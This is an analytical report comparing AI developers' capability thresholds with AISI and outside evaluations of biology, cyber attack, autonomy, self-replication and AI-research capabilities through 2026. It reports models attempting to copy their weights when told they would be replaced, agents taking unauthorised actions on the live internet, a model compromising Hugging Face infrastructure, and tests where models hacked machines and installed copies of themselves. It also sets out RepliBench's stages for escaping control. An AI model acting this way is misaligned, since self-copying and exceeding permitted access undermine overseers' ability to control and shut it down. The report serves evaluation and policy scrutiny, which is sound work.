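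Google DeepMind returned to an inability claim with Gemini 3 Pro, three months after saying that it could not make one for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but kept its extra protections in place as a precaution. The following month, AISI reported that models helped novices write virology protocols. The two conclusions are compatible because AISI measured success at one written task, while Google was judging the expected harm from a whole attack. AISI's report also covers models only up to October 2025, so it does not include Gemini 3 Pro.

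OpenAI did not go back in this way. It had justified treating GPT-5 as High by saying that it expected more capable updates, so it had a reason to keep the protections even if GPT-5 itself was harmless. By 2026, SecureBio was mainly concerned that OpenAI's models could help experts with sophisticated planning. That concern is closer to the subject of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which covers experts and new threats, than to that of its High threshold, which covers novices.

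Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction from Google. By 2026 it distinguished between known and novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, gives the threshold for known weapons in much the same terms as in 2025, but limits it to chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. According to the notes, Anthropic assessed that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" this threshold, a more definite statement than it made about Claude Opus 4. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model too as reaching the threshold for known weapons.

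In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. A claim that a model cannot help with novel weapons is hard to test because there may be no existing answer to compare the model's work with.

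In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a set of creative biology questions. Their designers guessed that experts would score about 10%, and the model averaged 45%. Anthropic could not say what score would be dangerous, so it compared the model with its predecessor, which had scored 41%, and took the small difference as weak evidence against a large increase in capability. It warned that a series of small rises could hide the crossing of an important threshold. A sudden jump would be easier to see, but only after Anthropic had trained the model.

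## Cyber capabilities and the developers' cyber thresholds

Testers can get closer to real conditions in cyber security than in biology. A model can attack real software on an isolated network without endangering anyone, it doesn't need a person to carry out its plan, and testers can tell whether it broke in. But the developers' cyber thresholds mostly concern whole operations against well-protected targets, and most tests in 2025 covered only individual parts of one.

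### Four levels of skill

AISI sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them, using four levels defined in the Trends Report's glossary. The task counts below come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used 70 of the 96 tasks AISI had by July 2026.

| Level | Experience in cyber security | Who might have it | Tasks |
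|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or none, but some technical skill | A data analyst or engineer | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | A less skilled hacker for hire or an opportunistic criminal | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | A ransomware developer or a security analyst | 19 |
| Expert | At least 10 years | A veteran with deep knowledge of several areas | 8 |

AISI tests these skills with "capture the flag" exercises. In each one, a short piece of text, the flag, is hidden in a deliberately flawed system, and the model has to find and exploit the flaw to retrieve it. A simple program can mark the answer by checking whether it matches the flag, so AISI doesn't need the language-model judges that it needs for biology.

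The Trends Report defines apprentice-level tasks as needing less than one year of experience in its summary, but one to three years in its glossary. AISI used the longer range again in July 2026, so that is probably the working definition. Readers who rely on the summary will think the tasks were easier than they were.

The best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task. This is a much weaker result than the one for apprentice-level tasks, because a model only has to solve a single expert-level task to achieve it.

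AISI thought these scores might understate what the models could do, because it often could not train the models further and it limited the computing power for each attempt. Better software around one leading model also raised that model's score by nearly 10 percentage points.

### From a single task to a whole attack

A capture-the-flag exercise tests one skill on a system known to contain a flaw. A real intruder has to complete many steps across different machines, and failing at any step can end the attack.

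Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model has the same chance of completing each one, and the first failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at 80% of steps will complete the attack less than once in a thousand attempts. At 90% it will finish 3% of the time, and at 98%, 52% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, and models can often try again, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show how a model can do well on single tasks without ever finishing an attack, and why a fairly small gain in reliability can take whole attacks from almost impossible to routine.

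AISI uses a cyber range, a network of computers that imitates a possible target, to test whether models can carry out whole attacks. The range in the Trends Report had nine flags, which together made up one multi-step attack, but AISI published results for only the first three. By late 2025, models increasingly captured the easiest of the three but seldom the other two. AISI tested each flag separately, so models' failures on the harder flags did not result from failing earlier ones.

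### The October 2025 update

Bengio and colleagues reached a similar view from public evidence. Their October update covered the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025. The finalists' automated systems, which search software for flaws and repair them, found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 61%. These are combined totals for all the finalists, so no single system necessarily did that well.

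The contest was about defence, but attackers also need to find flaws. If a system can find a flaw but cannot fix it, the discovery helps an attacker immediately but helps a defender only once someone writes a patch. Defenders have the advantage that a software company can search its own code before releasing it, and usually has better access to that code than an outsider does. The contest shows that AI was already useful for finding flaws, but not whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it.

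Bengio and colleagues also cited a forecast from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber threats. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking more effective and efficient up to 2027, but that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before then. British intelligence analysts use "almost certain" to mean a probability of at least 95% and "unlikely" to mean roughly 25% to 35%.

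The update found that AI could not yet carry out a full attack without human guidance. This agrees with AISI's results, in which models completed individual tasks but failed at the later stages of a cyber range.

### Single tasks in 2026

AISI's set of single tasks became too easy in the spring of 2026. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. AISI reported in May that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five every time. (Tokens are the chunks of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.) Without the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth too, and success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon.

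Both models were far above AISI's earlier trend, in which the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months. That estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models was left out. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, going from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months, but Claude Mythos Preview came out a little over six months after Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat, because other models were already better at cyber tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI said it was unclear whether the two new models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

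AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times its usual limit. A year earlier, no model could complete any expert-level task.

### Whole attacks in 2026

The rise on cyber ranges was steeper. AISI has published results from three of them since the Trends Report.

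| Range | What it simulates | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network of about 20 machines, which would take an expert about 20 hours | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and 6 of 10 for a newer version; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A 7-step attack on an industrial control system | The newer Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
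| Zero Energy | An attack on a better-protected company network, with no deliberate way in | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

No model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, including the attempts that failed, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On the Cooling Tower range, Claude Mythos Preview at first got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

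Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck. The Decoder had reported two completions by GPT-5.5 and AISI later reported three, but a difference of one means little in so small a sample. Completing Cooling Tower for the first time is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

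A model's progress also depends on how much computing power an attacker uses. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper on the first two ranges, compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. Performance rose by about the same amount each time the testers multiplied the computing power by the same factor, with no sign of a plateau. A result at 100 million tokens is therefore not the most a model could achieve.

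The earlier ranges contained a weak path for the models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI applied stronger security controls to Zero Energy and did not plant a way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's attacks took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429, while those of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

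Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence of reliability, though they could still occur by chance if the true success rate were about 74%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra excludes runs that did not finish, so it may slightly overstate the model's performance.

AISI published these results on 1 December 2026. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy before 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI wrote that the two models had carried out original security research by themselves, which it had not seen on its ranges before, and called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the public could not expect the same help.

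### The limits that no longer hold

Three limits from the 2025 assessments no longer apply. Models can now complete most expert-level tasks, their time horizon exceeds the length of AISI's longest tasks, and they can carry out a simulated attack from beginning to end without human guidance. Since December 2026, they have been able to complete such an attack on a reasonably well-protected network as well as a weak one.

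The October update's finding about unaided attacks no longer fully holds outside simulations either. In July 2026 OpenAI found that a combination of its models, which it had been testing internally with reduced refusals, had compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a later incident at AISI, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one test. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most such cases over the summer the models got in through basic means. These incidents are therefore stronger evidence of weaknesses in real organisations than of models' ability to defeat strong defences.

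AISI's published tests have not yet shown that models can beat human defenders. Zero Energy had no human defence team. On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, a model could set off any number of security alerts without penalty, whereas in a real company an alert might lead someone to disconnect the affected machines. An attentive security team may therefore stop a model that needs 15 hours to get through a network before it finishes.

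*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evading detection it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. If evasion has hardly improved while the other two skills have, tests without defenders probably overstate how much the danger to well-guarded networks has grown. They may understate it for small organisations, many of which have nobody monitoring their networks.

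### The National Cyber Security Centre's later assessments

The NCSC became much more worried in autumn 2026. Its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely (a probability of about 80% to 90%) to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations. A separate NCSC assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), extends the earlier forecast to 2028.

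In November the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It blamed longstanding weaknesses that organisations had left unfixed to save money. The forecast is therefore partly a judgement about defenders, since better models are more dangerous where known weaknesses remain.

One of its officials, Dave Chismon, had argued in September that AI would favour attackers because defenders cannot use it as freely. Martin's account does not suggest that the number of attacks yet reflected this advantage. Geo News reported that attackers have used AI against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. But in September Martin found no rise in attacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches.

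The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on the day AISI published it. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised technical teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

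The NCSC's May 2025 forecast has held up only in a narrow sense. Nobody has publicly documented a fully automated, advanced attack on a well-defended organisation, and the NCSC had not ruled one out before 2027. But the forecast was plausible because models could not complete a long attack by themselves, and within a year they could do so in simulations.

### The companies' thresholds in 2025

The three developers differed more in how they handled cyber security than in how they handled biology. The table shows their policies in 2025 and the conclusions in their system cards. A "hardened" target is one that its owner has set up and updated to resist attack.

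| Company | Cyber threshold | Conclusions in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 had not reached it |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber Uplift Level 1, as defined early in the year: the model significantly assists with high-impact attacks and cuts their cost at least tenfold | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the level itself |
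| Anthropic | No formal threshold at any AI Safety Level | No verdict; Anthropic tested its models and kept the risk under review |

OpenAI also had a Critical level, which a model would reach if it could, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and turn them into working attacks. A model would also reach it if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

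Google's original definition depended on cost, which capture-the-flag scores do not measure. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, or $1,000 at an assumed wage of $50 an hour. AISI paid roughly $85 for a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6. A model that finished every run at that price would cut the cost almost twelvefold, but one that finished a third of its runs would cut it about fourfold. A small improvement in reliability could therefore take a model past the threshold without any new skill. In September 2025 Google changed the definition to depend on expected harm at a severe scale, as it did for biology, and cyber ranges are even further from measuring that.

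In the second half of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could still claim that their new models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, though neither could claim this about biology for every new model. But OpenAI's models were quickly getting closer to its High threshold for cyber capability. In December the company reported that its models' success rate on capture-the-flag exercises had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It said it would prepare for each new model as if it might reach High.

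### The first models to reach a threshold

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming and the first that it treated as High in cyber security. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, the same reason it had given for treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

Later models came with tighter limits on access. In June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a few companies as part of its work with the US government (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, as High.

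On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical-level cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It was the first model to which the company had given that rating in any domain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence:

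- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws had appeared in the training data, so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws along the way.
- In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

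OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer on cyber capabilities. It never gave one on biology for ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5. Testing an attack on software takes far less time than a laboratory trial, so developers have much less excuse for leaving a cyber conclusion unresolved from one model to the next.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, then limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. It planned to extend that access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. In August it had also given vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of its existing model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had found frontier models refusing their requests. Finding a flaw looks much the same whether a person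 means to fix it or exploit it, so restrictions aimed at attackers easily block defenders too.

No formal cyber threshold required Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, but it did so anyway. When it announced the model in April 2026, it gave access to selected organisations for defensive work instead of releasing the model to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws. AISI's results confirmed this ability that month.

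In 2025, Google DeepMind did not find that any model had reached its cyber threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model it reported as reaching the alert threshold. It did so because it thought a revised model might reach the full threshold within months.

Restricted releases give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. That time is limited because the best downloadable models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests in July 2026.

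### Whether Critical was the right verdict

Outside testers only partly agree on what Astra can do. AISI said the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra meet the Critical threshold. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

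Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as hardened, and OpenAI's definition does not specify how much protection a target must have. Zero Energy, a simulated company, followed many of the practices that security specialists recommend, and the models attacked it without a planted route. That fits the part of OpenAI's definition about carrying out a new attack from a broad goal. But Zero Energy had no defence team, so it was easier to attack than a bank with one. Irregular's "fully hardened" targets may have been more like such a bank.

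For the part of the definition about unknown flaws, OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These two successes are impressive, but the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and breaking into a browser doesn't show that Astra could break into a power station. The public evidence for Critical is stronger for whole attacks on company networks than for unknown flaws across many kinds of system.

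OpenAI's decision was still reasonable, because meeting either part of the definition is enough for a Critical rating, and AISI's later test is independent evidence that the model meets one of them. Irregular's result is a good reason not to take "Critical" to mean that the model can break into anything.

### The companies' verdicts and AISI's trend

Set side by side, the dates give a more favourable picture of the companies than the ones for biology.

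| Date | AISI's results | Companies' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | A model first completes an expert-level task | Google DeepMind puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at its alert threshold |
| Second half of 2025 | Models seldom capture the harder flags on a range | OpenAI and Google DeepMind find their models below their main thresholds |
| February 2026 | AISI cuts its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High |
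| April 2026 | A model first completes a whole range | Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview |
| August and September 2026 | | OpenAI first cannot rule out Critical for Astra, then confirms it |
| December 2026 | AISI reports that two models have solved Zero Energy | |

In 2025 the developers' statements were consistent with AISI's trend. Models were improving quickly at single tasks but could not sustain an attack, and both OpenAI's High threshold and Google's Cyber Uplift Level 1 were about attacks. The developers had never claimed that their models lacked expert skills, so expert-level scores did not contradict them.

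OpenAI then acted slightly ahead of AISI's published results. It adopted the High safeguards two months before any model completed one of AISI's ranges, and rated Astra as Critical three months before AISI reported on Zero Energy. Part of this lead comes from publication delays. AISI did not publish its February estimate until May, and developers can see AISI's results before the public does, so OpenAI may have known more than the table shows.

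OpenAI's record is better in cyber than in biology. GPT-5 was below High in August 2025, OpenAI gave warning in December, and a successor was possibly at High six months after GPT-5. The warning and the steep rise in capture-the-flag results over those months weaken any argument that OpenAI was late.

Anthropic kept up with the trend in practice but not in its formal policy. In 2025 it had formal thresholds for weapons that none of its models had demonstrably helped anyone to build, but none for cyber attacks. One of its models was the first to complete AISI's simulated cyber attack, and Anthropic restricted that model even without a threshold. Outsiders had no published standard against which to check the decision, and would have had none if Anthropic had decided to release the model.

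Google DeepMind gave the earliest formal warning of the three. Its alert threshold worked as intended in spring 2025, at about the time that models first completed an expert-level task. It is harder to judge whether its decisions on the full threshold were equally timely, because they depend on estimates of attackers' costs and expected harm, which AISI's 2025 results did not cover.

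## Autonomy, self-replication and AI research

In these assessments, "autonomy" covers three abilities: working alone on a long task, copying itself to other computers, and speeding up the research that produces better models. Many businesses want models that can work alone. A model that could copy itself would be hard to switch off, and one that sped up research could shorten the time that developers and governments have to prepare for every other danger. A model may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might spend a day repairing software without being able to rent a server, or greatly speed up research while a person still approves each step.

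One AISI chart has separate lines for simplified AI research, simplified self-replication, and "precursors", the more basic skills that dangerous abilities would build on.

### Long tasks

AISI asked experts to estimate how long each of its software tasks would take a skilled person. On tasks estimated to take at least an hour, the best models' success rate rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025. The tasks were well scoped, so the models did not have to work out what was being asked of them.

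AISI's figure is compatible with the rise in METR's leading time horizon from 18 minutes to over two hours, which Bengio and colleagues reported in October 2025. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete more than half of all one-hour tasks, but AISI's group includes every task of an hour or longer. By the formula given earlier, with β at 1, a model with a 90-minute horizon would average 43% on a set with equal numbers of one-hour, two-hour and four-hour tasks.

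Some of the progress came from the scaffold, the software around the model that lets it use tools. AISI found that in late 2024, the best scaffolds made by outside developers raised average success on SWE-bench, a public set of real programming problems, by almost 40% over the same generation of models in a basic scaffold. A new model in a basic scaffold usually did worse than the previous generation's best agent. The gap had narrowed by late 2025, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the test had become too easy.

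Agents did much worse at ordinary office work. Bengio and colleagues cite a customer service simulation in which the best agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks. Specialists judged the simulation realistic in 90% of cases. In a simulated software firm, the best agents completed 30% of 175 tasks, and on open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. Many of these tasks involve sending emails or gathering information, so their length was probably not the main obstacle. Bengio and colleagues attribute part of the failure to agents' inability to learn how a particular workplace operates, as a new employee would.

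The latest time horizons are far longer. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that horizons on their mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

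The two hours of October 2025 and these 27 hours are not directly comparable, because METR changed the tasks twice in between. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In November it added much longer ones. But the choice of tasks alone can't explain a rise of more than tenfold in 13 months.

The November tests also included tasks that a computer cannot grade. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on these tasks. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason for these weaker results is that developers train models by rewarding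 correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming but hard when answers cannot be checked quickly. The choice of a research direction is also hard to check quickly, so a 27-hour time horizon is weaker evidence of research ability than of programming ability.

### RepliBench

AISI tests self-replication with RepliBench, a benchmark it built by breaking the process into parts. To copy itself and survive, a model would have to:

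1. obtain its own weights,
2. obtain computing power to run them on, which may mean earning or stealing money,
3. install and start the copy on the new machines,
4. keep the copy running when someone tries to remove it.

The tasks are simplified versions of these steps. In one, the model must pass the identity checks that financial services require, and in another it must buy computing power from a cloud provider.

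The Trends Report gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 tasks. The success rate rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two frontier models by summer 2025. Models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there.

As with cyber attacks, a model can do well on separate tasks and still rarely complete the whole sequence. A model that succeeded at the four stages 90%, 80%, 40% and 30% of the time would average 60%, but if the stages were independent, it would complete all four less than 9% of the time. It would also have to avoid detection throughout, which RepliBench's separate tasks do not require. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

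AISI's original paper on RepliBench used a more generous measure, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) cites its finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts reaches 50% on this measure. The measure makes sense only if a model could keep trying without its failures alerting anybody.

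### Being able to and trying to

AISI defines self-replication as a model copying itself without an explicit instruction. RepliBench, however, instructs the model to do each step, so it measures whether a model could replicate but not whether it would without being told to. AISI reported in 2025 that there was not yet any evidence of models attempting self-replication spontaneously.

Other researchers had seen models attempt self-replication in situations designed to provoke it. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of servers and came under operational pressure. In an earlier study, frontier models that learned they were about to be replaced sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere. Nobody had told these models to replicate, but the researchers had given them a motive and an opportunity, so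 whether the attempts count as spontaneous is partly a matter of definition. The attempts suggest that whether a model tries to replicate depends on its situation, so the absence of attempts in ordinary testing may not hold as companies give agents more access and longer assignments.

### Copying a model onto a vulnerable computer

In earlier experiments, models had copied themselves to machines that they could already access. In May 2026 Air and colleagues, who work at the research group Palisade, published what they believe to be the first test in which a model also had to break into the target by itself. They told an agent to break into another computer on the network and set up a working copy of a model there. The closed models they tested improved quickly:

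| Model | Release | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. This makes a large difference for GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 15% of all runs. Excluding refusals is right for a test of ability, but it overstates how often that version of the model would have carried out the instruction.

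Outsiders do not have the weights of Claude and GPT models, so these models copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, instead of themselves. The experiment skipped the first step on AISI's list, which for a closed model would mean stealing its weights from its developer's servers. Qwen models did copy themselves, and the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse. In one demonstration it spread to three more machines in under three hours, with each copy attacking the next target and no human help after the first instruction.

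The target computers were very easy to break into, with one simple flaw each and no other defences. The researchers made sure that the agent could find the next target, and they supplied machines powerful enough to run the model, which are much rarer than ordinary computers. The result shows that the newest models can now install a working copy of themselves on another machine if its defences are poor, which removes one of the limits AISI reported in 2025. It does not show that a copy could pay for its own computing power or survive a determined effort to remove it.

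### AI research in the two assessments

Neither assessment measured whether AI was speeding up AI research. AISI tested models on simplified research and development tasks and charted their progress, but the Trends Report does not discuss those results separately. Bengio and colleagues relied on studies of how scientists use AI. Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve were helping researchers improve algorithms. But one evaluation of papers produced by an autonomous research system found shallow literature reviews, many failed experiments and occasional invented results. AI-generated research ideas also scored lower than the human ideas that were later published. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems were useful assistants but not autonomous scientists.

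Even a perfect score on simplified tasks would be weak evidence that AI speeds up research. The October update cites two studies of programmers that show why. In large experiments at several companies, people with AI tools completed 26% more tasks. In a controlled study, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI on large projects they knew well. Both studies used models that could write good code, so the effect on speed depended on the people and the project as much as on the model.

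Researchers also do things other than programming. If AI makes a share *f* of someone's work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

If a researcher spends 40% of their time on code and coding becomes ten times faster, they work 1.6 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, they would work only 1.7 times as fast. This calculation may be too pessimistic, because people can do more of the tasks that have become faster. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied economic models to Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, each model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He noted that others at METR disagreed.

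When researchers work faster, model improvement does not speed up by the same factor either. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, calculates how much faster researchers would have to work for models to improve twice as fast. The argument has three steps.

First, models improve because developers find better algorithms and use more computing power for training. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

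Second, finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of research effort, so tripling progress takes nine times the effort. In this model, Cotra's range becomes four to nine.

Third, researchers pursue the easiest ideas first, and faster research uses them up sooner. After several months at the higher speed, researchers would need even more help to keep up that speed. Cotra's final guess is that they would have to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, though she stresses how uncertain this is.

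An AI system that made researchers twice as fast might only modestly increase the rate at which models improve. A test of the system's research skills is an even less direct measure of that increase than researchers' speed is.

### Thresholds for AI research in 2025

The companies' frameworks dealt with AI research directly. These are the levels they used in 2025 and the conclusions in their system cards:

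| Company | Lower level | Higher level | Conclusions in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | The model dramatically accelerates AI progress | Claude Opus 4 had reached neither |
| OpenAI | High: the model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Critical: the model fully automates AI research, or helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 had not reached High |
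| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | The model can replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither |

(Google DeepMind treats its two as separate capabilities and does not rank them, but the second is plainly harder to reach.)

In 2025, all three companies concluded that their models lacked these capabilities, whereas for biology they said they could not rule out dangerous capabilities. Outside evidence supported the conclusions about autonomy and AI research. An entry-level researcher's project lasts weeks or months, while the best models had a time horizon of a few hours and failed most of the tasks in a simulated office.

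The levels describe different things, though. Anthropic's lower level and Google's second are about whether a model could replace people, while Google's first and part of OpenAI's Critical level are about how quickly the company is progressing. If every researcher used AI heavily, it could double the pace of research without replacing anyone, so a threshold based only on replacement would not capture the speedup.

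Anthropic and OpenAI dropped self-replication from their release decisions. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's first policy listed it among the capabilities that required ASL-3 protections. The second version, in 2024, reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not require them, and the third, in 2026, left it out of the ASL-3 thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI moved it from the categories that can hold up a release to those it only researches. The companies were lowering its status while AISI's measurements of the ability rose from under 5% to over 60%. One defence of the change is that a model able to survive by itself would probably reach a cyber or AI research threshold first. That may be right, but Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold when Claude Opus 4.6 did well on Palisade's test.

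### From tests to staff surveys

Anthropic's AI research tests stopped being informative as models began to pass them. *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, pointed to an Anthropic system card that described all of the company's AI research tests as close to saturation. In the card's survey of heavy users of the model, the median respondent reported being twice as productive, and the average response was over three times. wunan doubted these figures because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

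Anthropic again used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also drew on private test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it. The survey was small, offered respondents too few choices and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated a major field.

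METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In July 2026 Anthropic adopted a threshold about exactly that. Cotra summarises it as two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects that its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
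2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI and not to faster growth in computing power or other resources.

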